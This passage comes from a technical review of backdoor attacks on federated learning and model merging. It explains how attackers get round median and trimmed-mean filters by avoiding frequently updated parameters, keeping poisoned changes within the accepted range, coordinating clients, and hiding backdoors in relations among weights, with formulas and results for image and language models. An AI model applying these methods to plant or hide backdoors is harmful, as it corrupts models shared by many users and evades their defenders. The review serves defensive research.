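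The poisoned vector stays the same while the rest of the model keeps changing, so it may work less well in later rounds. Yoo and Kwak therefore had the malicious client train the vector against several versions of the shared model from earlier rounds, which raised the backdoor's success rate to 98%. Poisoning the vectors of all words spread the attack over more parameters but reduced both clean accuracy and the backdoor's success, because the backdoor then relied on vectors that honest clients were also changing.

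Nearly all clients send values close to zero for the parameters that hold this backdoor. This protects the backdoor from averaging but exposes it to the median, which is also close to zero however large the malicious value is. Yoo and Kwak found that the coordinate-wise median stopped the attack, and that the backdoor made noticeable gains only when about 20% of clients were malicious. Random selection of clients may explain that threshold. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and ten are selected per round, at least half of those selected are malicious about once in 40 rounds, and the experiments ran for 50 rounds or more.

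They also report that taking the median slowed aggregation so much that training took four to five times as long, even though they applied it only to the word vectors.

### Parameters that later training leaves alone

A rare word's vector is an extreme case of a parameter that honest clients leave alone. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, looked for such parameters throughout the model. They had observed that in ordinary training, most of the length of the combined honest update comes from a very small number of coordinates. If the backdoor depends on one of these coordinates, the next honest update may well undo it.

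The malicious client can't see the next honest update, but it can work out the last combined one from the models it receives. It marks the few percent of coordinates with the largest values, and trains on poisoned data while holding its own changes there at zero. In symbols, if $S$ is the set of marked coordinates, the malicious update must satisfy

$$\Delta_j = 0 \quad \text{for every } j \in S$$

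Neurotoxin avoids only the coordinates in $S$, the few parameters that benign updates change most. It can still change all the others, which make up well over nine tenths of the model, though it is sometimes mistaken for an attack on a few hidden parameters.

Zhang and colleagues measured how long a backdoor lasts by counting the rounds from when the attacker leaves until the backdoor's success rate falls below 50%. The server limited the length of each update in all these tests.

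| Task | Ordinary attack | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction, first set of phrases | 11 rounds | 67 rounds |
| Word prediction, second set | 17 | 70 |
| Word prediction, third set | 18 | 54 |
| Word prediction, one-word trigger | 32 | 122 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 116 | 279 |

The one-word trigger was difficult for the attacker because the word was common. Honest clients constantly change the vector of a common word, so a backdoor that relies on it soon disappears. The attacker made the backdoor last almost four times as long by avoiding the coordinates that change most.

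In GPT-2, a larger language model, backdoors were so easy to plant that Neurotoxin gave no significant advantage. Avoiding too many coordinates also made backdoors fade sooner. In another word-prediction test, backdoors from ordinary attacks lasted 44, 78 and 124 rounds with the three sets of phrases, but only 6, 1 and 16 rounds when the malicious client avoided the busiest 45% of coordinates. At least some of the busier parameters were evidently useful for making a backdoor last.

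It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from location alone. On CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin's backdoor was much less sensitive to changes in the weights than the ordinary backdoor. A standard measure of the steepest curvature in its error was 210, compared with 899 for the ordinary one, so a change of the same size would do less damage wherever it landed. But when the server added a little random noise to every coordinate, Neurotoxin's backdoor lost a larger share of its life, which fell from 70 rounds to 41, while the ordinary backdoor's fell from 17 to 13. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary backdoor already had to withstand constant disturbance from honest updates, while Neurotoxin's parameters had changed fairly little before the noise was added.

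Later attacks adjust the trigger as well as the parameters. *Coupled Trigger Optimization and Vulnerable Parameter Alignment for Persistent Backdoor Attacks*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, attributes a backdoor's persistence to storing the triggered behaviour in parts of the model that training naturally preserves. Its method searches for a trigger and a set of parameters that suit each other. It favours parameters that are stable and important, rather than only avoiding those that change most. A parameter can be important to the main task and still hardly change, because honest clients' training has already converged on its value.

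*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) seems to recommend the opposite, because it tries to separate the backdoor from the main task so that honest updates don't dilute it. The two ideas are compatible if the separation concerns how the model responds to the trigger and the stability concerns which parameters store that response. Both methods also optimise the trigger instead of fixing it in advance, as in the single-bit attack. Sharing parameters with the main task clearly helps an attacker by making the backdoor harder to remove without harming that task. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Fed-CBE*, blame this entanglement for the accuracy that models often lose when a defender tries to clean them.

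### What location means for a filter on each parameter

A filter that works one parameter at a time has no information about how many parameters carry the backdoor. For each parameter, it can use only how the malicious value compares with the honest values. An invented example shows how much the result depends on the honest clients. Four honest clients and one malicious client send values for three parameters, and the malicious value is always 2 above the honest mean. The last three rows give the distance between each rule's result and the honest mean.

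| | Honest clients agree | Honest clients disagree | Honest clients hardly move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest values | 4.9, 5, 5, 5.1 | −6, −1, 3, 8 | −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 |
| Malicious value | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | +0.03 | +0.67 | +0.03 |

Both rules remove almost all of the malicious change to parameters that honest clients agree on or hardly move. When honest clients disagree about a parameter, the malicious value lies in the middle of theirs, and both rules give it more influence than plain averaging would.

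Embedding poisoning with a rare word belongs in the right-hand column, which is why the median stopped it. Similarly, the Dim-Krum paper, which presents a defence for text models, reports that backdoored updates stand out in a small fraction of coordinates. The critical convolutional layers of ResNet-18 probably belong mostly in the middle column, since they deviated little from honest versions and the backdoor survived both rules. But Zhuang and colleagues used a distance that adds up the differences across a whole layer, so it could miss a few coordinates with large deviations.

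The median's effect on Neurotoxin is harder to predict. The malicious client looks only at the combined update, which in this example is 5, 1 and 0 for the three parameters, so it would avoid the first parameter and use the other two. But a small combined value can mean either that honest clients didn't change the parameter or that they changed it a lot in opposite directions. The median treats these cases very differently, and Zhang and colleagues did not test Neurotoxin directly against it.

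An attacker who faces a median therefore has to trade off how long a backdoor lasts against how easily it can be hidden. A backdoor lasts longest in parameters that honest clients hardly change, but even a small malicious change stands out there. Malicious values are easier to hide in parameters on which honest clients disagree, but honest training keeps moving those parameters. A malicious client that takes part in most rounds can still use these parameters, because it can keep restoring whatever the honest clients undo.

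## Does a backdoor need coordinated changes, and does breaking them up destroy it?

A filter might stop a backdoor without identifying any malicious values. The response to a trigger usually depends on many parameters working together, and a filter that treats each parameter separately may accept only some of the attacker's values. The shared model then receives only part of the backdoor, which may not work.

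Coordination here can mean that changes to different parameters reinforce one another inside the network, that several malicious clients work toward the same backdoor, or that one client builds on its earlier updates in later rounds. Model replacement needs only one client and one round, but its update still changes many parameters at once.

### The patchwork argument

The argument that coordinate-wise aggregation should destroy a backdoor has four steps:

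1. The model responds to the trigger because many parameters have changed in ways that work together.
2. A coordinate-wise rule can take its value for each parameter from a different client.
3. The combined update is therefore a patchwork that no client trained.
4. The malicious changes in it no longer fit together, so the trigger stops working.

Nobody seems to have published this argument for the median or the trimmed mean, so these steps are reconstructed from related claims. The earlier example with five clients produced such a patchwork, because the median took each of its three values from a different client.

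In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), mixing the clients' updates with the coordinate-wise median did not stop a targeted attack, which makes the model misclassify chosen inputs and needs no trigger. The model gave the attacker's answer with confidence close to 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. It also learned its ordinary task, which the paper attributes to the median using information from all the clients instead of simply adopting one client's update.

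The closest published work to the fourth step is *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025). Their defence builds a new model from modules, such as complete weight matrices, taken from two or more models that may have backdoors. They describe a backdoor as a fragile shortcut through particular modules, and argue that its location is rarely the same in different backdoored models, so swapping modules breaks it. The location may vary less among federated clients, since Zhuang and colleagues found that the layers critical to a backdoor were much the same whatever weights training started from.

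### How small changes add up

Let $z$ be the score that the model gives the attacker's chosen output when the input carries the trigger. If an update changes each parameter $w_j$ by a small amount $\delta_j$, the score changes by approximately

$$\Delta z \approx \sum_j \frac{\partial z}{\partial w_j}\,\delta_j$$

The derivative is the sensitivity of the score to parameter $j$, meaning how fast the score rises as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. A change to the parameter helps the attacker when it has the same sign as the sensitivity.

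Suppose a model has a million parameters, each with a sensitivity of 0.01 or −0.01, and a malicious client changes each of them by 0.001. If every change has the same sign as its parameter's sensitivity, the score rises by 10. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves up or down by about 0.01. In both cases, each change alone moves the score by only 0.00001.

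Garg and Goel (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, put backdoors into trained models by searching for new weights that each stayed within a small fixed distance of the original value. Small shifts can also add up in federated learning. Fenaux and colleagues attacked a rule that averages updates within random groups and then takes the median of the group averages for each parameter. They describe the shift in each parameter as minor but the total shift as large. With two malicious clients out of 20, the attack success rate was 99.81%.

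The formula supports the first step of the patchwork argument, because the changes need a common direction. But it undermines the fourth step, because each term contributes the same amount whatever happens to the others. If a rule discards a random half of the malicious changes, about half of the rise in the score remains. Honest values replace the discarded changes, and their effects on the triggered score should mostly cancel out unless honest training opposes the backdoor.

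It also explains why we can infer little about backdoors from a guarantee about distance. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that a coordinate-wise rule that is robust for each parameter is robust overall, where robust means that the output stays close to the honest mean. In the example above, the helpful changes and the random ones both have length 1, so they are equally harmless when measured by distance, but their effects on the triggered score differ by a factor of about a thousand.

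### A toy network whose parts need each other

The sum is only an approximation, and it fails when changes multiply one another. Consider a tiny network in which nine trigger pixels, each with the value 1, feed one hidden unit through nine input weights. The hidden unit feeds the attacker's output through one output weight. All ten weights start at 0, and the attacker raises each of them to $t$. The trigger's effect on the output is then

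$$9 \times t \times t = 9t^2$$

With $t = 0.667$ the effect is 4. The first-order sum is 0, because changing any one weight while the other nine stay at 0 does nothing.

The left column of the table shows what remains of this backdoor when a filter blocks part of the update. In the right column, the output weight is already 1 before the attack, because the hidden unit is also used for the ordinary task. The attacker makes the same ten changes.

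| What the filter lets through | Output weight starts at 0 | Output weight starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | 4 | 10 |
| Half of every change | 1 | 4 |
| All but three of the input changes | 2.67 | 6.67 |
| All but the output change | 0 | 6 |

In the left column, halving all the changes removes three quarters of the effect, because the input and output changes multiply together and both are halved. Blocking a third of the input changes removes only a third of the effect. Blocking the output change removes all of it, since the whole signal passes through that weight. In the right column, the attacker doesn't need the output change, because the trigger can use an existing connection.

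Real attacks usually resemble the right column more, since malicious clients start from a partly trained model with working connections. Li and colleagues write this out for a two-layer network without nonlinear steps. If the trained weights are $W_1$ and $W_2$, and the attack changes them by $\Delta W_1$ and $\Delta W_2$, the backdoor adds

$$B = W_2\,\Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2\,W_1 + \Delta W_2\,\Delta W_1$$

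The first two terms each combine one change with existing weights. Only the last term depends on both changes, and Li and colleagues found that it is typically much smaller than the others. In the right column of the toy example it accounts for 4 of the 10, because the changes there are large compared with the existing weights.

By the same expansion, if we ignore the small joint terms, combining $\Delta W_1$ from one backdoored model with $\Delta W_2$ from another gives a mixture that contains one part of each backdoor. The opposite mixture contains the remaining parts, so swapping separates the parts of each backdoor without erasing any of them. Li and colleagues prove that, in this simplified network, the mixtures' outputs are on average at least as far from the backdoored models' outputs as those of a plain average are. But a model's output can differ from a backdoored model's and still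 predict the attacker's label.

#### Repeating the attack over rounds

A malicious client can also restore a weakened backdoor by sending the same changes again. Suppose the filter passes half of every change, and the client sends the same ten changes in two consecutive rounds. In the left column's network, the weights rise from 0 to 0.333 after the first round and to 0.667 after the second. The effect is 1 after the first round and reaches the full 4 after the second.

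This assumes that honest training doesn't change the weights between attacks. If honest training halves them after the first round, the second attack brings them only to 0.5 and the effect to 2.25. Further rounds bring the effect closer to 4, as long as the client keeps taking part. But if the filter rejects the output change every time, the effect stays at 0.

How strongly honest updates counteract a backdoor depends on the model and the trigger. Wang, Koyejo and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks*, point out that well-designed networks often have flat regions, where changing certain parameters hardly affects the error on ordinary data. Honest updates to those parameters are small, so a malicious client can outweigh them with a smaller update. Edge-case triggers make these regions even flatter, because honest clients have no examples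 on which the backdoor would cause an error. Wang and colleagues add that the attacker doesn't have to outweigh the honest updates to every parameter.

### Breaking up real backdoors

The most direct experiments come from model merging, which combines the parameters of several separately trained models once. Li and colleagues merged a clean text classifier with one that had a backdoor triggered by rare strings of letters. The clean model alone gave the attacker's label to 4.1% of the triggered sentences, and a backdoored one gave it to all of them. They compared four ways of merging:

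| Method | How it combines the two models | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Takes the mean of each parameter | 39.3% |
| TIES | Drops small changes, then settles on one sign for each parameter | 69.2% |
| DARE | Drops changes at random and enlarges the rest | 43.2% |
| Module switching | Takes complete modules from one model or the other | 12.2% |

TIES and DARE both mix models one parameter at a time, and neither removed more of the backdoor than plain averaging did. Module switching did far better, but part of its advantage may come from selection, because it builds several candidate models and uses a small set of clean examples to pick the one that looks least like a backdoored model.

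Li and colleagues merged two image classifiers with different backdoors. Averaging reduced one backdoor's success rate to 13.7%, while DARE left it at 83.3%. DARE may have preserved the backdoor because, in the first-order sum, dropping half of the changes at random and doubling the others leaves the total effect about the same. These results can't be used to predict how a median would perform, because two models can't form an honest majority.

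*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) comes closer to the real case, with only four clients. With four values per parameter, the median and the trimmed mean both average the middle two. Both filters cut the backdoor's success rate from 94.9% under plain averaging to 49.8%.

#### Why part of a backdoor can fail completely

Weakening a backdoor doesn't always weaken the attack proportionally. The model gives the attacker's output only if that output scores higher than every alternative, so a small loss can stop the attack when the scores are close. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) shows this in a test that averaged a backdoored language model with a growing number of other models, which shrank the malicious change to a half, a third, a quarter and so on.

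| Models averaged | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 91.67% | 87.5% | 16.67% | 4.17% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the loss came between a third and a quarter of the original change. The percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so the test set may have been very small, but that is unlikely to explain a 71-point drop. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) found a similarly steep curve starting from a clean model. They subtracted the clean model from a backdoored one, parameter by parameter, and added multiples of the difference back to the clean model. As the multiple grew, the attack success rate rose sharply while accuracy on ordinary images held steady.

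Whether the trigger still works depends on how strong the backdoor was, as well as how much of it gets through the filter. A filter that blocks half of a backdoor may hardly affect the attack success rate if the backdoor was strong, but could disable it if it was weak.

Random damage to the weights gives equally mixed results. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes 1,000 noisy copies of one backdoored model. The noise was about as large as the difference between two backdoored models. The copies lost clean accuracy, but their attack success rate stayed high. This is weaker evidence that the backdoor survived than it seems, because a badly damaged model can have a high attack success rate by giving nearly every input the attacker's label.

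*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tests this more carefully, limiting the noise to an amount that lowers accuracy by five points. Backdoors that the attacker built by editing weights directly still worked on more than 98% of triggered inputs. The paper also reports that backdoors made of many small perturbations do not withstand random noise. This need not conflict with the first-order sum, in which random changes mostly cancel, because noise that lowers accuracy by five points may be far larger than the perturbations that carry the backdoor.

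### When clients coordinate

The patchwork argument assumes that values from different clients don't fit together. If all the malicious clients send the same update, it doesn't matter which one supplies a given value. In *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), 12 of the 51 clients were malicious, and all 12 sent the same update, which made small changes to many parameters. The trigger was a patch of bright pixels.

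| Attack success rate | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 36.9% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% |

The backdoor did much better under the trimmed mean, which was supposed to break it up, than under plain averaging. Averaging diluted the backdoor's small changes among 51 clients, while the trimmed mean discarded many of the honest values that would have diluted them. Averaging isn't a safe choice either, because when Baruch and colleagues used larger changes in a second test on digits, the backdoor reached 100% under averaging too.

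Malicious clients can coordinate without sending identical updates. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) presents an attack in which a group of clients steers training toward a backdoored model the attacker has already trained. Their updates share this target, whereas updates from honest clients with heterogeneous data move the model in varied directions. A mixture of values from several malicious updates would therefore still tend to move the model toward the backdoored one.

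Coordinated attackers can also defeat the rules completely. In the study of aircraft engines, two of the four clients attacked together, to ruin the predictions rather than to plant a backdoor. The median and the trimmed mean produced exactly the same error as plain averaging, because both rules need an honest majority and half of the clients were malicious.

A backdoor whose trigger is split among clients may not need every client's contribution. Lian and colleagues found that single pieces of the trigger worked fairly well by themselves. *FedSurrogate* (2026) describes this distributed attack as one where aggregation reconstructs the complete trigger behaviour from the fragments. If the backdoor depended entirely on that reconstruction, blocking one client could disable it.

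The attack in *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) does depend on the server accepting updates from several malicious clients. It targets systems in which every client adds random noise to its update for privacy. The malicious clients choose noise that cancels when the server adds their updates together. For example, to make the change $b$, one client sends $b + r$ and another sends $b - r$, where $r$ is a large random vector. The average of the two updates is $b$, but if the server rejects one of them, the noise left in the other obscures the backdoor.

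According to the paper, existing defences usually remove some but not all of the malicious updates, and the backdoor signal weakens as more are removed. A median should disrupt this attack more thoroughly, because the noise cancels when the updates are summed, and a median doesn't sum them.

### Backdoors hidden in relations between weights

Two constructions from 2026 are extreme cases of coordination among parameters, in which every weight looks ordinary and the backdoor lies only in a relation among many weights. In both, one party prepares the complete model and hands it to someone else, so neither is an attack on federated learning.

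Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, study networks whose first layer is a matrix $A$ of random numbers that training never changes. A malicious trainer generates the matrix together with a secret vector $\mathbf{z}$, so that in every row $i$

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, z_j \approx 0$$

Adding $\mathbf{z}$ to any input then hardly changes the model's output. The backdoors described so far produce a label the attacker chose, whereas this secret makes the model give nearly the same output for two very different inputs.

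The construction is statistically undetectable, meaning that if the first layer compresses its input strongly, even an observer with unlimited computing power who reads every weight has almost no chance of telling a backdoored model from an honest one. Honest matrices contain such vectors too. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find one in a reasonable time, but the malicious trainer knows one from the start.

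Mixing its weights with others would easily destroy a backdoor like this. For example, if a row has the weights 0.8, −0.3 and −0.5, and $\mathbf{z}$ is (1, 1, 1), the sum is 0. Replacing −0.3 with an equally ordinary 0.6 raises the sum to 0.9, so the weights no longer cancel. The patchwork argument would hold for this backdoor, but the backdoor doesn't arise in federated averaging, because it depends on a layer that training never changes and that no client therefore updates.

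Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, alter classifiers that someone else has already trained. In each of the final layers, they pick some of the columns of weights, where one column holds all the weights leading into one neuron. They change column $j$ by

$$\eta_j + \xi_j\, s$$

Here $\eta_j$ is random noise drawn separately for each column, $\xi_j$ is a random multiplier, and $s$ is a secret direction with only a few nonzero entries. Individually, the changes resemble noise, but they can be detected because the weights along $s$ rise and fall together from column to column.

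Finding that pattern is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection, a statistical problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve under these conditions. The backdoor is therefore computationally undetectable. This is a weaker guarantee than statistical undetectability, because unlimited computing power could reveal the backdoor. Like a standard backdoor, it has a trigger and a target label. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the network, and reduced clean accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 points.

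This backdoor still worked after independent noise was added to the altered weights, because its signal adds up along $s$ and the noise does not. A backdoor that relies on weights cancelling exactly would not tolerate such noise. Knowing that a relation among weights is hidden is therefore not enough to tell whether noise would destroy it.

The proofs also don't carry over to a malicious client. Choudhary and colleagues compare their backdoored model with a clean model to which they added the same kind of noise. A federated server can compare a malicious update with honest ones, which don't look like pure random noise. Neither paper tested whether its backdoor would survive taking the median of the updates. But both show that examining every weight separately can reveal nothing about whether a backdoor is present.

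### Why disruption doesn't follow

The first three steps of the patchwork argument mostly hold. A backdoor spread over many parameters needs coordinated changes, although the single-bit attack shows that a backdoor need not be spread out. Coordinate-wise rules mix values from different clients, and the result usually doesn't match any single client's update. But to defeat the backdoor, the rule must also block changes the trigger needs, or enough changes that the model no longer produces the attacker's chosen output. It must keep blocking them faster than malicious clients can restore them.

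The median and the trimmed mean may do this better than random deletion would, because they reject extreme values. An experiment by Pawlak and colleagues suggests that extreme values can be especially useful to an attacker. They compared one backdoored model with several clean ones and kept only the coordinates where the backdoored value fell outside the range of the clean values. In seven of eight tests, this produced the strongest backdoor after merging, and keeping the same number of random coordinates did not work as well. Their method also adds up the differences from the clean models, which makes the selected changes larger, so part of the advantage may come from their size.

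If clean models resemble honest clients' models, a trimmed mean would discard the malicious values at those coordinates. A malicious client that ignores the filter during training could therefore lose the most effective part of its backdoor, but one that expects the filter can spread the same effect over many smaller changes, each within the range of the honest clients' values.

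## How can a backdoor pass a filter that checks every parameter?

A coordinate-wise filter limits how far malicious clients can move each parameter in one round, but it still allows some movement. A backdoor gets through if the attacker keeps every change within the limit and the changes together make the model respond to the trigger. The limit for each parameter depends on the share of malicious clients and on how much the honest clients' updates to that parameter differ.

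### How far malicious clients can move a median

Suppose 100 clients send values for one parameter, and 20 of the clients are malicious. The malicious clients send very large values to push the median up as far as possible. The 50 smallest values then all come from the 80 honest clients, so 50 of the 80 honest values, or 62.5%, lie below the median. Sending even larger values would not move the median further.

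With a malicious share $e$, the same argument gives the highest median $m$ the attacker can reach:

$$(1-e)\,F(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad F(m) = \frac{1}{2(1-e)}$$

Here $F(m)$ is the share of honest values below $m$. If the honest values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the greatest distance the median can move from the honest mean is

$$m_{\max} = s\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-e)}\right)$$

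where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentile of the normal distribution into a number of standard deviations.

| Malicious share | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 48% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest values below the median | 55.6% | 62.5% | 71.4% | 83.3% | 96.2% |
| Largest shift | 0.14$s$ | 0.32$s$ | 0.57$s$ | 0.97$s$ | 1.77$s$ |

The table assumes many clients. With few clients, the median also depends on which honest clients happen to take part. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) restates a known bound that includes both effects. For malicious shares below one fifth, the squared error of the median is at most on the order of $s^2(1/n + e^2)$, where $n$ is the number of values. Adding clients shrinks the first term but not the second if the malicious share stays the same.

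The normal distribution is only a convenient assumption. If the honest values cluster more tightly around their centre, the attacker can't move the median as far. For a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak, an attacker with 20% of the clients can move it by at most about 0.20$s$. If more than a quarter of the honest clients send exactly zero and the others split evenly between positive and negative values, the same 20% can't move the median at all. This is why the median could stop a backdoor stored in the vector of a rare word.

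Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, credit a 1964 paper by Huber with showing that the median minimises the largest possible shift in the combined value of a single parameter. The result covers all rules whose output rises by a constant when every input rises by that constant. The 0.32$s$ therefore results from looking at one parameter at a time, and replacing the median with another such rule cannot lower it.

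### Small values do better against the median than against the average

An attacker who wants to stay inconspicuous will send moderate values. Suppose the malicious 20% all send the same value $a$, measured from the honest mean. Averaging then moves the parameter by $0.2a$, but the median moves by the full $a$ as long as $a$ is at most $0.32s$, because the malicious values occupy the middle of the sorted list.

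The next table compares the rules, with every figure in units of $s$. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest 20% of the values. In the last column, the malicious values are centred on $a$ but vary from client to client as much as the honest ones do.

| Malicious value $a$ | Average | Trimmed mean | Median | Median, malicious values spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
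| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

When the malicious values are small and identical, the median lets through five times as much of the attack as plain averaging does. It protects better than averaging only when $a$ exceeds about 1.6$s$. When $a$ is small, the trimmed mean lets through less than the median because it averages the malicious values with the honest ones it keeps. But it keeps fewer honest values than plain averaging does, so it lets through more than plain averaging until $a$ reaches about 2.1$s$.

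The last column is closer to ordinary data poisoning, where each malicious client trains separately and its updates vary with its data. Small shifts in the updates then move the median about as much as they move the average. This fits the earlier finding that ordinary poisoning of the whole model worked almost as well under the median as under federated averaging.

Coordination helps an attacker because it concentrates the malicious values, which don't have to be exact copies. If their spread is a tenth of the honest values' spread, about 70% of a 0.2$s$ shift still gets through the median.

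Averaging is still not a safer rule overall, because an attacker who knows that the server averages can send arbitrarily large values. The median limits the damage, but within that limit a group of coordinated clients has more influence than its numbers would give it in an average.

### A Little Is Enough

The attack by Baruch and colleagues exploits this gap. They dispute that an attacker must change at least some parameters a lot, as defences of the time assumed. The attacker looks for the range of values around the mean of the honest updates that a trimmed mean will accept, then searches for a backdoor within that range.

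#### The permitted range

Baruch and colleagues give an example in which 24 of 50 workers are malicious and all send the same value $v$. If at least two of the 26 honest values lie above $v$, the malicious values fill the middle of the sorted list and $v$ becomes the median. Baruch and colleagues express those two workers as 4% of all 50 and calculate that 4% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean.

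The calculation overstates the attacker's range, because only the 26 honest workers can supply the two values above $v$. At 1.75 standard deviations, only about one of the 26 is expected to have a value that high, and the chance that at least two do is about 28%. Using two out of 26 instead gives a range of 1.43 standard deviations. A conference reviewer of the paper by Baruch and colleagues also counted only honest workers when stating the condition. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) reran the attack with the same numbers of workers and put the limit at about 1.5.

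The difference hardly matters in this example. If too few honest values lie above $v$, the median is one of the highest honest values, or halfway between one of them and $v$. Either way, it is far from the mean, because with almost half the workers malicious, the median must fall near the edge of the honest values.

The difference matters more in the experiments, which used 51 workers, 12 of them malicious. The malicious workers need 14 honest values above theirs. The original formula allows a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations, but counting only honest workers reduces this to 0.36. For the main backdoor tests, Baruch and colleagues chose a limit of 0.2, which is below both figures.

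#### Training a backdoor inside the range

To find suitable values, the attacker trains a model on images with the trigger while penalising changes that use up too much of the range. If $\delta_j$ is the change to parameter $j$, $s_j$ is the honest spread for that parameter and $z$ is the permitted number of standard deviations, the penalty is

$$\sum_j \left(\frac{\delta_j}{z\,s_j}\right)^2$$

A change of half the permitted size adds 0.25 to the penalty, and a change of twice the permitted size adds 4. After training, the attacker cuts any change that is still too large back to the limit. All the malicious workers then send the result.

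Unlike the distance penalty in the attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, this penalty is specific to each parameter, because it divides by $s_j$. It penalizes large changes less where honest workers disagree more, so training moves the backdoor toward the parameters that a coordinate-wise filter protects least.

The attacker needs to know the means and spreads of the honest updates, but it doesn't have to see the updates themselves. In these experiments every worker's data came from the same distribution, so the malicious workers could estimate the means and spreads from their own honest training. That would be harder with heterogeneous data, although heterogeneity also increases $s_j$, which widens the range. One reviewer pointed out that the paper did not make clear whether the 12 workers in the experiments used only their own data.

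#### What the backdoor tests found

The trimmed mean did worse than averaging in the main tests, which used a patch of bright pixels as the trigger. The full results also report clean accuracy and cover two more rules, Krum and Bulyan. Bulyan selects a set of updates with Krum and then takes their trimmed mean.

| Rule | Digits: attack success | Digits: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy |
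|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 36.9% | 96.0% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 95.3% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 95.3% | 84.3% | 51.9% |

Without an attack, clean accuracy was 96.1% on digits and 59.6% on CIFAR-10. The backdoor barely lowered it on digits, but lowered it by four to eight points on CIFAR-10 under the three robust rules. An operator training a model for a new task might not notice that drop.

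The shift calculation shows that the trimmed mean let through much more of the backdoor than averaging. For a parameter at the edge of the range, 12 of the 51 workers send a value 0.2$s$ from the honest mean, and averaging reduces this shift to 0.05$s$. Baruch and colleagues used a version of the trimmed mean that keeps the 27 values nearest the median. The 12 malicious values sit almost exactly at the median, so the rule keeps all of them, along with the 15 or so closest honest values. Under the normal model, this shifts the result by about 0.19$s$, nearly four times as much as averaging does. The more common version, which drops the 12 highest and 12 lowest values, would allow a shift of about 0.09$s$. It might have resisted the attack better, although Baruch and colleagues expected similar results for all versions.

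Averaging also failed in the second test on digits, where the attacker widened the range to one standard deviation and gave the backdoor more weight in training. Averaging let through up to 0.24$s$, slightly more than the trimmed mean did in the first test, and clean accuracy was still 95.6%. The other rules did worse than averaging on ordinary images.

Averaging also failed to stop a narrower backdoor, meant to make the model misclassify one particular training image. Under all four rules, the model gave the attacker's label for that image more than 95% of the time. This result is less surprising, because learning one wrong answer takes a much smaller change than learning to respond to a pattern on any image.

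Baruch and colleagues tried the same approach to ruin a model instead of planting a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, with a fifth of the workers malicious and every parameter shifted by one standard deviation, accuracy fell by 28% under averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum. A filter can therefore leave a model less accurate than plain averaging does when the malicious values are moderate. The tests do not show that a filter can't distinguish malicious values from honest ones, because a shift of this size lies outside the range in which the malicious value becomes the median.

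The attack has become a standard test of robust training. In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, by Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), malicious workers send the honest mean plus one standard deviation. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026), the malicious workers try several shifts between −2 and 2 standard deviations and send the one that moves the server's result furthest. Both versions test whether training still reaches a good model. A rule that passes these tests may still let a backdoor through, because an attacker planting one cares about the direction of the shift as well as its size.

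### Why small errors add up

A limit of 0.32$s$ for one parameter says little about a model with a million of them. If malicious clients shift every parameter by $c\,s$, and the honest spread $s$ is the same everywhere, the length of the total shift across $d$ parameters is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} (c\,s)^2} = c\,s\,\sqrt{d}$$

With a million parameters, each with standard deviation $s$ and shifted by $cs$ where $c = 0.32$, the combined shift has a Euclidean length of 320$s$, even though no parameter has moved by more than a third of a standard deviation.

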